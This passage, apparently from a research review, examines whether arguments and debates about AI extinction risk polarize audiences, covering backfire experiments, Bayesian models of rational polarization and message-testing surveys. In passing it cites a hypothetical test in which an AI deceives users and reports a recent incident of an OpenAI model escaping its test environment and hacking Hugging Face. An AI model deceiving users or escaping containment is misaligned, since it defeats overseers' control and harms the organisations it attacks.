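The comparison group in these two experiments read four arguments in favour of their position rather than no arguments. If those arguments also hardened views, the comparison could have hidden some of the hardening among people who read opposing arguments. Velez and Liu checked this in the second experiment by looking at changes over time, and found that the views of people who read only supporting arguments mostly stayed the same or softened.

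There was also very little room for views to harden. In the first experiment, average certainty was already 97 out of 100, and 71 percent of participants had chosen the maximum. The lack of hardening in the first two experiments is therefore weaker evidence against the effect than one would expect from the number of participants.

In the third experiment, people's agreement with their own position fell by half a point on a seven-point scale after they read a passionate but civil paragraph against it. This drop is about a quarter of a standard deviation, similar in size to the effect David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found when canvassers talked to voters on their doorsteps. It was larger among people who knew more about politics. Taber and Lodge's theory predicts the reverse, because knowledgeable people can draw on more counterarguments.

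Velez and Liu then had the model write an emotionally charged paragraph attacking what the person had said. A participant who wanted free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". They also introduced the two new scales, on which few people started at the maximum. This time people's positions hardened on both measures. The increase equaled 56 percent of the gap between the most and least politically knowledgeable people in the control group for willingness to bear costs, and 17 percent for willingness to defend the position.

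Velez and Liu changed both the tone and the scales in the fourth experiment, so they could not tell which mattered. In the fifth, they compared civil and hostile paragraphs on the same scales. The civil version made people less willing to defend their position, and the hostile version left them more willing to make sacrifices for it. They conclude that vitriolic arguments were uniquely polarizing.

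That conclusion seems a little stronger than the numbers support. The hostile paragraph increased willingness to defend a position in the fourth experiment but not in the fifth. The hostile paragraph had an effect of 0.20 on willingness to bear costs, and the civil one had an effect of 0.09. If the three groups were about equal in size, the difference of 0.11 has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so chance could easily explain it. The evidence that tone matters is better for willingness to defend the position, where the two effects differ by 0.20 with a standard error of about 0.09. But on that measure, the civil paragraph reduced people's willingness and the hostile one had no effect.

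Even if the hardening in the last two experiments is real, it is a backfire effect rather than attitude polarization, because each person read a single attack on their own view and nothing from their own side. The experiments therefore do not show that a bad-tempered debate would polarize its audience. They also measured willingness to fight for a position, which anger might increase without changing anyone's beliefs. If the same happened with AI, a sceptic mocked by a speaker might become keener to campaign against regulation while still putting the risk of extinction at 2 percent.

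### A hardened minority

Almost all of this evidence consists of averages. In Velez and Liu's third experiment, readers softened by 0.51 points on average. The average would be the same if one reader in ten had hardened by a full point and the rest had softened by about 0.7. Researchers cannot directly identify any readers who hardened, because they cannot observe how someone who read the argument would have answered after reading the unrelated text instead.

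Taber and Lodge found hardening in subgroups, and researchers who have since reported backfire have usually found it in narrow groups of passionate people. *Why People "Don't Trust the Evidence"* (Kraft, Lodge and Taber, 2015) reviewed several studies of public beliefs about science and found intense scepticism toward scientific evidence among ideologues, whatever the topic. This scepticism is not itself polarization, but it suggests that ideologues are a group in which to look for it. Such people may also have more influence than their small numbers would imply. Nyhan observes that the small group of Americans who consume a great deal of political misinformation may be especially visible or influential in conversations with others.

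Small subgroups produce many false positives. In Nyhan and Reifler's second Iraq experiment, for example, the correction worked on conservatives as a whole. Nyhan and Reifler then looked at the participants who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, only eight of whom were to the right of centre. The correction failed to persuade these eight, and their apparent move in the wrong direction just missed significance even at the 10 percent level. Velez and Liu describe the result as a backfire effect among committed conservatives, which is a stronger claim than Nyhan and Reifler made.

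Larger samples have not so far revealed a minority whose views harden. In their third experiment, Velez and Liu split people by ideology, political knowledge, attentiveness and the quality of their written answers, and the civil argument softened views in every group. They also found no sign of hardening on particular topics in the second experiment. These results make it unlikely that any large and easily recognised group hardens in response to civil arguments. They are weaker evidence against hardening in a small group that shares some unmeasured trait. If a message hardened some people's views and softened others', its readers' answers would usually be more spread out than the control group's. Researchers could check for this without identifying the people whose views had hardened.

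Velez and Liu also quote a review by Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer (2020), which left three possibilities open. Backfire may be hard to produce in whole groups, it may depend on very specific claims, situations or people, or it may not exist. The result with the hostile paragraphs is some evidence that backfire does exist, if other researchers can replicate it.

### From a paragraph to a debate

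Most of these participants read a few sentences or a short article alone. A debate audience spends an hour or more with the arguments, sees who is making them, hears each side answer the other, and may notice when the rest of the room laughs or applauds. Any of these could encourage people to take sides. But a longer debate also gives people time to understand the opposing case, and a speaker can address an objection before a listener uses it to dismiss everything else.

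Velez and Liu asked people to compare GPT-3's arguments with human ones and found that its opposing arguments were just as persuasive. This counters the most obvious objection to short treatments, that their arguments were too weak to provoke anyone. They add that, on the standard theory, weak arguments should produce *more* hardening, because readers can easily refute them and then feel surer of themselves. These points address the quality of the writing, but not the features of a live event that short treatments lack.

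A debate's tone could make it more or less likely to harden opinion. Speakers can be ruder than newspaper writers, but usually to each other. In Velez and Liu's experiments, the hostile paragraph attacked what the reader had just written about an issue they cared deeply about. Someone in the Toronto audience who was mildly worried about AI heard Yann LeCun disagree with Yoshua Bengio, which is a much less personal challenge. A closer match to the experiments might be a stranger on social media calling someone an idiot for worrying about extinction. Nobody has run this kind of test on AI extinction in either setting.

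### After the arguments stop

Taber and Lodge, Nyhan and Reifler, and Velez and Liu all measured opinions right after people finished reading, so we can't tell from their results whether a hostile paragraph changed someone's mind for good or only made them angrier for a few minutes. The softening after civil arguments might also be brief.

The evidence is better on how long corrections last. According to Nyhan, their effects can persist for weeks but often fade, and people drift back to what they believed before or to whatever suits their party. In April 2011 Obama released his long-form birth certificate to answer the false claim that he was born outside the United States. Belief that he was born in the country rose immediately, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. False beliefs about Iraq lasted much longer. In a 2015 poll, 42 percent of Americans and 51 percent of Republicans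 still said that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction there.

Those figures could easily be mistaken for evidence of backfire. Nyhan's explanation is that many people never see the correction, and those who do keep hearing the original claim from politicians and media they trust. In the weeks before the 2016 US election, only 3 percent of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. If the same holds for AI, a debate could briefly bring believers and sceptics slightly closer, and months of one-sided podcasts could then undo the change. A researcher who surveyed both camps years later and found them as far apart as ever might wrongly conclude that the debate had hardened their views.

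## Can two reasonable listeners move apart after hearing the same arguments?

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two people can follow the rules of probability perfectly and still move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Psychologists had long treated this attitude polarization as a sign that people reason badly. In 1982 Lee Ross, who had worked on the death penalty experiment, and C. A. Anderson wrote that it was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable" for learning from evidence.

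The rule that matters most here is Bayes' rule, which describes how a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so 20 percent is the same as odds of 1:4. The rule is then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A listener should raise her estimate of the claim's probability if the ratio is above 1, lower it if the ratio is below 1, and keep it the same if the ratio is 1. In a debate, the evidence might be that a speaker made a strong argument, or that her opponent had no good answer to it.

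### How the choice of scale can widen a gap

Suppose an argument doubles the odds that each of two listeners assigns to an AI catastrophe. The first starts at 5 percent, or odds of 1:19. Doubling them gives 2:19, which is 2/21, or 9.5 percent. The second starts at 50 percent, or 1:1, and moves to 2:1, which is 66.7 percent. The gap between them has grown from 45 percentage points to 57, although both gave the argument the same weight.

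The gap between the two listeners grows when measured in probability, p, but not in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Doubling anyone's odds adds 0.69 to their log-odds (using natural logarithms), so both listeners move by the same amount and stay 2.94 apart.

A rebuttal that halved both listeners' original odds would take them to 2.6 and 33.3 percent, and the gap would shrink to 31 points. A researcher who worked only in percentage points might conclude that warnings divide audiences and rebuttals unite them. The test for whether an argument's effect depends on the listener's starting estimate has the same problem. If every listener doubles their odds, the rise in points grows with the starting estimate up to about 41 percent, then shrinks. Most audiences will include many people who start below 41 percent, so the researcher could easily conclude from the test that believers were more receptive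 than sceptics.

Log-odds can mislead too. On that scale, a fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is a bigger change than doubling the odds three times, even if the person meant "very unlikely" both times. An answer of 0 can't be converted to log-odds.

Log-odds are better for checking whether people gave an argument the same weight. Jern and colleagues also use them because several studies suggest that people's sense of uncertainty roughly follows that scale. Percentage points are more useful for judging what a disagreement means in practice, since expected deaths are proportional to the probability of extinction. If a believer's estimate rises and a sceptic's falls, they have moved apart on both scales.

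### Warnings from company leaders

Two listeners can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leaders of several AI companies warn that AI could cause human extinction. One listener starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the danger is real. She thinks such warnings are four times as likely if it is, because otherwise the leaders would have little reason to alarm their customers. Her odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of about 63 percent.

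Another listener starts at 10 percent and thinks the warnings serve as marketing because they imply that the product is very powerful. He considers them half as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. His odds fall from 1:9 to 1:18, a probability of about 5 percent. The gap between the two listeners has grown from 20 percentage points to 58.

If the sceptic thought that companies would advertise in this way whether or not the danger was real, his likelihood ratio would be 1 and he would stay at 10 percent. To lower his estimate, he has to believe that leaders who saw a real danger would be less likely to talk about it, perhaps because they feared regulation.

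It may also seem that the two listeners are just using different rules of evidence. Jern and colleagues set a stricter test. They assume that people agree about how the parts of a situation affect each other, and differ only in their beliefs about background facts. The company example can pass this test. Suppose both listeners accept these chances that the leaders would issue a warning:

| | Danger is real | Danger isn't real |
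|---|---|---|
| Leaders speak candidly | 85% | 12.5% |
| Leaders speak to promote their products | 35% | 87.5% |

The first listener thinks there is a 90% chance that the leaders are candid. For her, the probability of a warning is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80% if the danger is real, and 0.9 × 12.5% + 0.1 × 87.5% = 20% if it isn't, which gives her ratio of four. The second listener puts the chance that they are candid at only 10%, so the same calculation gives him 40% if the danger is real and 80% if it isn't, a ratio of one half. They polarize because they trust the leaders to different degrees.

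Jern and colleagues prove, for simple situations with two or three variables, that reasonable listeners can move apart only if there is some background factor of this kind. If the listeners' other beliefs bear on the evidence only through the claim itself, both must become more confident in the claim or both must become less confident. If something else also affects the evidence, such as the speakers' motives, one listener can become more confident while the other becomes less so, which can move them apart or toward each other. So people who think a believer and a sceptic can reasonably move toward each other in this way can't insist that moving apart is always unreasonable.

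### What the death penalty students might have been thinking

One explanation for the 1979 experiment depends on what the students thought of experts. Alice is 80 percent sure that the death penalty deters murder, and also 80 percent sure that the expert consensus says it doesn't. Bob has the opposite opinions. Both assume that a study gets the right answer 90 percent of the time if the consensus is correct, but that researchers' biases make it no better than a coin toss if the consensus is wrong. Two studies would then contradict each other 50 percent of the time if the consensus is wrong and 18 percent of the time if it is correct.

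When Alice and Bob read two conflicting studies, both should therefore become more suspicious of the consensus. Each thinks the experts disagree with them, so Alice goes up to about 88 percent and Bob goes down to about 12 percent. An AI debate could have the same effect on a believer who thinks most experts dismiss the danger and a sceptic who thinks most experts exaggerate it, though nobody has shown that it does.

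In a 1991 study by Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became surer that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became surer that it isn't. Jern and colleagues similarly suggest that the supporters may have expected breakdowns and cared mainly about containment, while the opponents may have thought that a safe plant wouldn't break down. Experts with different worldviews could disagree in the same way about a contained AI accident.

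These explanations depend on participants having held certain beliefs, but nobody asked them whether they did. Jern and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the experiments can't prove irrationality while such explanations remain plausible. Their models also can't explain why, in some similar studies, only people with strong views diverged. And in the death penalty case, views may not have polarized at all, since the polarization has appeared only in people's own reports of how they had changed.

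Jern and colleagues tested whether people can reason this way, using a medical puzzle given to 417 people online. A patient had one of four invented diseases from two classes. Participants saw how common each disease was, said which class was more likely, and then saw two contradictory test results. In one version, one test pointed to the most common disease and the other to the rarest. The sensible response was to treat the result pointing to the rarest disease as a probable error and become more confident in the original diagnosis.

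When the experimenters pointed out that the tests couldn't both be accurate, 43 percent of people became more confident, compared with 22 percent in a control version where the tests should have cancelled out. Without the reminder, people were still more likely to become more confident than in the control version, but the most common response was to become less confident. Only a minority adjusted as they should have, even though the puzzle was much simpler than a debate about extinction and gave them no reason to prefer either answer.

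Jern and colleagues argue that not every reaction can be explained as rational, because some patterns of belief change break the rules of probability whatever else a person believes. Their example is a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red after every spin, whether it lands on red, black or green.

This provides a test for the two people who heard the company leaders. On the numbers in the table, if the leaders had not issued a warning, the sceptic's estimate should have risen from 10 percent to 25, and the believer's should have fallen from 30 to just under 10. A sceptic who would lower his estimate whether or not he heard a warning is making the gambler's mistake.

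### Looking harder at the other side's case

The listeners in these examples differ in what they believe before they hear the evidence. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly asks whether they could also reasonably differ in how closely they examine it. He begins with a dogmatist who reasons that his belief is true, so any evidence against it must be misleading and he can ignore it. Kelly considers this clearly unreasonable. If two equally reliable authorities disagreed, the dogmatist would agree with whichever one he happened to ask first.

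Participants in polarization experiments examine evidence against their views more closely than evidence for them, and often find real problems with it. Kelly imagines two ways Cebes, a character in Plato's dialogues, might reject Socrates' argument that people have immortal souls. Cebes might reject it simply because he thinks the conclusion is false. Or his disbelief might lead him to examine the argument so carefully that he notices a subtle equivocation. In the second case he has a good reason to reject the argument, even though he would have missed the flaw if he had been neutral.

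Kelly applies the same reasoning to alternative explanations. How strongly a fact supports a theory depends partly on what other explanations a person has thought of, and people search harder for alternatives to theories they disbelieve. Suppose researchers report that an AI system deceived its users during a test. A believer might immediately take this as evidence of danger. A sceptic might keep thinking and realise that the test instructions could have encouraged deception. Both have the same data, but only the sceptic has thought of this explanation, so on Kelly's account their conclusions can differ and both be reasonable.

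This defence works only if the flaw is real or the alternative explanation is a good one. Another problem, which Kelly acknowledges, is that someone who looks for flaws mainly on one side will end up with a biased collection of them. He compares this to hearing about a man called Leopold only from an acquaintance who passes on everything bad about him and withholds everything good. It is reasonable to think badly of Leopold until you find out what the acquaintance is doing, and then you should adjust your opinion. Kelly accepts that people who know about this tendency in themselves, including his own readers, should be less confident in the beliefs that have benefited from it. People who have followed many AI debates very likely know about it, so they should be less confident too.

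Whether people *should* look harder at evidence against their views is a separate question, which Kelly treats as a practical one about how to spend limited time. He points out that scientists sensibly devote more effort to anomalies than to results their theories already explain. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) reads him as committed to the view that this uneven scrutiny is rational, but he is more cautious about extending the point from science to ordinary thinkers.

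### Becoming more extreme on purpose

A sceptic who closely examines an argument for AI extinction risk should become more sceptical if she finds a flaw and less sceptical if she doesn't. On the standard view, these possible shifts cancel out on average, so she can't expect the search to push her in either direction. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst 2023) argues that she can sometimes expect it to push her in a particular direction.

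Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, went to a liberal university while his friend Dan stayed in a conservative town, and both could have predicted which way their opinions on guns would go. That predictability is a problem for standard Bayesians, who hold that a person's present estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. In the company example, the first listener thinks there is a 38 percent chance of a warning, which would take her to 63 percent, and a 62 percent chance of no warning, which would take her to just under 10. The weighted average is 30 percent, where she started. Someone who knew that a warning was coming could predict that the listeners would polarize, but the listeners themselves couldn't. Dorst objects that models like Jern and colleagues' leave out people who can see their own polarization coming.

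His explanation is that some evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a reasonable person can't be sure how to respond to it. He illustrates this with a word puzzle. A woman called Haley has seven seconds to look at a string of letters with gaps, such as P?A?ET. Some English word fits the string if a fair coin has landed heads, and none does if it has landed tails. If Haley thinks of "planet", she knows that the coin landed heads. If she thinks of nothing, there may be no word, or she may have missed an obvious one.

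In Dorst's simplest model, there is no word half the time, and Haley should then lower her probability of heads from 50 to 33 percent. A quarter of the time she finds the word and goes up to 100 percent. In the remaining quarter she misses the word, but something about the letters looks promising, so she should go up to 67 percent, though she can't be certain this is the right response. Her average is ½ × 33 + ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 67, or about 58 percent. So she can expect the puzzle to make her more confident of heads, even though she moves closer to the truth in every case. A standard Bayesian would go down to 33 percent whenever she failed to find a word, so her average would stay at 50.

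Dorst tested this in an experiment. A solvable puzzle meant that a coin had landed heads for one group and tails for another. Average confidence in heads ended at 57.7 percent in the first group and 36.3 percent in the second. People who instead saw marbles drawn from urns, where the evidence was sometimes weak but easy to interpret, polarized significantly less.

Dorst compares looking for a flaw in an argument to looking for a word. Finding a flaw gives people clear evidence against the argument, but failing to find one leaves them unsure whether the argument is sound or they have missed something. People tend to be better at spotting flaws in arguments they disagree with. Someone who cares only about the truth might therefore always choose to look for flaws in the other side's arguments, and gradually become more extreme.

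That last step is hard to defend. Dorst accepts that if people expect each step to make them more accurate about *everything*, they can't predict with confidence that the steps will make them extreme. He avoids this problem by letting Haley forget the details of earlier puzzles and requiring each step to improve her accuracy only on the questions she should care about. He acknowledges that some readers will not want to call the result rational.

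*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the idea of ambiguous evidence. The post argues that Haley should begin with a probability for every combination of what might be true and what she might notice, including a vague feeling that the letters look promising. She would then know how to respond to anything she noticed, and her average would stay at 50 percent. Real people can't track so many probabilities, which the post considers a limit on their rationality.

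A commenter under the same post tries to show that Haley could lose money. Before the search, a trader buys a bet on heads from her for 50 cents and agrees to buy a bet on tails at the lower price she expects to think is fair afterwards. One of the bets must pay a dollar, and together they cost the trader less than that. Haley can refuse, because before the search she still thinks each bet is worth 50 cents.

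But the trader could wait and buy the second bet at whatever price Haley then considers fair. On Dorst's numbers, the trader would lose 17 cents half the time, gain 17 cents a quarter of the time and gain 50 cents the remaining quarter, for an average profit of about 8 cents. This doesn't contradict Dorst's proof, which rules out guaranteed losses on bets with fixed terms. It is still a problem for his claim that Haley is rational, because she could foresee that trading at prices she would consider fair would lose her money on average.

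### What a split audience can tell a researcher

If believers and sceptics moved further apart after a debate about AI extinction, that alone wouldn't show that either group was biased. They might trust different speakers or have noticed different flaws in the arguments. But a model in which they behave rationally doesn't show that they reasoned that way, and Dorst doesn't claim otherwise. He wrote in an earlier essay for Phenomenal World that he could not establish that people's actual habits are rational, only that they could be.

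Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, fitted Bayesian networks to experimental data on climate change beliefs to identify what contributes to polarization. A good fit means that people's answers are consistent with the model, but it is only weak evidence that they reason as the model does, because they might have reached the same answers in some other way.

A stronger test would ask listeners before the debate how likely each speaker would be to make their case if the danger were real, and how likely if it weren't. Researchers could use the answers to predict how far each listener should move, and then hold the debate. A sceptic who had called company leaders trustworthy beforehand, and salesmen only after they warned of extinction, would find it harder to claim that distrust explained his reaction.

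A listener who passed this test might still not be reasoning well. The sceptic in the company example updates correctly given his belief that the leaders are promoting their products, but he may hold that belief because he wants the danger to be imaginary. To detect wishful reasoning about AI, an experiment therefore has to change what people want to be true without changing what they know.

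## Do arguments for AI extinction risk change public concern when heard alone?

A debate about AI extinction can leave its audience's average opinion unchanged either because both sides persuaded people equally or because neither persuaded anyone. Telling which happened requires knowing how people respond when they hear only the case for extinction risk. Several experiments come close to testing this, but most measured something other than belief in extinction.

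### Five headlines about catastrophe

The largest and most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned people to see five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that saw no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across topics.

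The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings. "Capability" is how likely people thought AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. The adjusted p-values account for this, and values below 0.05 are usually considered significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
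|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
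| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people slightly more concerned about extinction. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people choosing the next answer up and the rest answering as they would have anyway. The ten-point scale gives weaker support, with an increase of about 3 percent of the scale's range, compared with 6 percent on the five-point scale in the same experiment.

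The capability question also doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is, since someone could believe AI is capable of wiping out humanity and still consider it extremely unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi saw that the question mixed different things together, so from May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. For existential risks, the article charts the average answers about likelihood but doesn't state how much the headlines changed them. The best-supported result is therefore that a few headlines make people somewhat more inclined to believe AI could cause a catastrophe.

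Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. They found no consistent sign of this. The fall of 0.42 in May supports the critics, but it just misses the adjusted threshold and didn't recur in June. In February, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability for immediate harm by nearly two thirds as much as they raised the rating for extinction. Part of the effect may have been that people became gloomier about AI in general. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats these results as evidence against distraction in individual people. Extinction warnings could still draw funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from present harms.

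### One sentence or a whole article

A longer text could have a larger effect than five headlines, which a reader might skim in under a minute. In an earlier study, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested how short texts and pictures affected opinion on developing, funding and banning AI. Their negative text was a single sentence ending with a warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who read neither a positive nor a negative sentence.

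For a survey experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers recruited 3,165 Americans in May 2024 and randomly assigned them to read a mock news article on AI's benefits, one on its risks, or only a short definition of AI. Both articles were just over 400 words long and covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. The results are evidence on general attitudes to AI, because the survey included no questions about extinction.

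The negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's impact on those areas and on their quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the positive article raised them by 0.40. The negative article also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21. The positive article raised support for development by 0.24 and had no clear effect on support for regulation.

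If warnings about extinction were also twice as powerful as reassurance, a balanced debate would leave its audience more worried. But a rebuttal differs from an article about AI's benefits. Yann LeCun mainly argued in Toronto that engineers can keep AI under control, which someone could accept without expecting AI to improve schools or hospitals.

The comparison with the control group is also weakened because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and people in the control group had no article to skip. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read the positive article and 877 who read the negative one. If the groups started out the same size, the study lost more than a third of the people assigned to an article, and those who remained may have been unusually attentive. The same rule applied to both groups of readers, so it can't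 easily explain why their expectations ended up 1.2 points apart.

Effects look much bigger when people report their own change in concern. In Noah Wilson's pilot experiment, described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people read about AI's catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes. Afterwards, 79 percent said they had become more concerned and 21 percent said they were "much more concerned". Wilson asked the same kind of question that made the death penalty students appear to polarize, so I would put far more weight on Hoes and Gilardi's quarter-point effect than on Wilson's 79 percent.

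### Bringing the danger closer

Perhaps extinction would worry people more if they thought it might happen soon. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran a similar test on job losses. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three groups that read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060.

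UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) found that three forecasts, taken together, modestly increased concern about technological unemployment. Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not increase concern more than those with later dates. The forecasts had no effect on support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining.

According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. That is plausible, but the 2060 forecast may not have worked better than the others, since one forecast can just reach statistical significance while another with almost the same effect just misses it.

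The fear of losing a job is very different from the fear of human extinction, because most people have seen somebody lose a job, and a worker can retrain or save money. An early date makes a danger more urgent but also gives people a reason to disbelieve the forecast, a difficulty the experiment raises for job loss that probably applies to extinction too. In the experiment, people also became more worried without wanting the government to do anything new.

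### Changing beliefs and getting people to act

Messages that change people's beliefs may not be the best at getting them to act, which is what campaigners need. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and they openly want to build public pressure for AI regulation.

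A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. On average, messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, and reached fourth place only among people aged 18 to 24.

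These scores are purely relative, because people had to pick the most and least compelling message in each set even if they found all 18 gripping or all 18 dull. Existential risk could therefore come last and still move people a great deal. Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't ask people for risk estimates before or after the messages, so we can't tell from this test whether the messages changed beliefs.

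A message about extinction risk may affect people's beliefs and their willingness to act differently. Someone who already puts the risk at 20 percent might finally write to her senator after reading it, without changing her estimate. Another reader might go from 1 percent to 5 percent, which is a large change, but still consider his job a much better reason to sign a petition. The measure of action is also indirect, because people were only predicting what would move them.

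Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction messages did poorly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The message test doesn't distinguish between these. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did moderately well, so avoiding the thought of death can't be the whole explanation. The success of messages about jobs and children fits the third explanation better, but it would also fit a simpler one, that many people don't find extinction very likely.

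The researchers add that years of prominent warnings haven't produced clear growth in public concern about existential risk. But polls over time can't show how worried people would have been if nobody had warned them.

Arguments about extinction may work better when they follow messages about more immediate harms. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and recorded their reactions to messages about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then describing the recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and ending with future catastrophe. Engagious concludes that this sequence makes a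 compelling case for safety rules to men and women of both ideologies. But this conclusion is about the whole sequence, so the points about jobs and children may have persuaded listeners who only tolerated the warning about catastrophe.

### What people say against the warning

People who hear only the case for extinction risk can still think of objections. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found in a survey that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. It then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers.

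Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the comments of the 342 people who disagreed. Many gave more than one reason, and some gave no reason that fitted a category.

| Objection | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
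| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was that other priorities matter more, which people can believe while accepting that AI might cause extinction. They might think climate change is more urgent, or object to the comparison with nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. An argument could raise such a person's risk estimate considerably without changing their answer about the statement. Younger people were especially likely to mention other priorities, at 43.3 percent compared with 27.8 percent of older people, though Rethink Priorities found this by searching through the data and wants a larger study to confirm it.

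People who said that AI wasn't a threat *yet* often felt no need to explain why nobody should prepare in advance. One pointed out that Siri couldn't even take down text messages reliably. That comment was about 2023 technology, and using newer systems may have changed some of these people's minds without any argument.

Only 8.8 percent mentioned human control, which was central to LeCun's case in Toronto. Some of those comments were much cruder than his, such as the claim that AI can only do what people program it to. A debate would therefore give many sceptics new arguments for their own side, as well as arguments against it. This is one reason to be careful about predicting a debate's effects from experiments that present only warnings.

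Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they disagree and may invent a reason when asked. If so, answering the stated objection would not change their minds. The sample also wasn't weighted to match the American population, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how common each objection is.

### Newcomers and experts

Hoes and Gilardi's article and the mock-article experiment report averages rather than results by prior position, so some committed sceptics could have reacted against the warnings without it showing in the results. On other political issues, people with opposing views who see the same information tend to shift in the same direction by similar amounts. Inferring from those issues, a large backfire effect among sceptics is unlikely.

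Experts are a useful test because many of them already have firm views. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. Field randomly assigned each of them one of four short texts, and 87 continued past the reading. Three of the texts were warnings: a summary of the problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article, didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated."

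Concern rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Field thinks this may reflect robust worldviews, and perhaps some defensiveness, but the sample is too small to support that. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 22 people, and the difference between two groups' average ratings would have a standard error of about 0.36 on the five-point scale. Adjusting for each person's earlier answer would reduce the standard error, but it would still be a little over 0.2 even if earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8. Field could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found in the public.

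There is some evidence that newcomers change their risk estimates more than experts do. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, 60 percent of those with little prior familiarity raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimates and none raised them. This isn't a clean test of a warning heard alone, because attendees heard a two-sided conversation and there was no control group. Familiarity is also different from prior position, since experts may already believe in the risk or doubt it.

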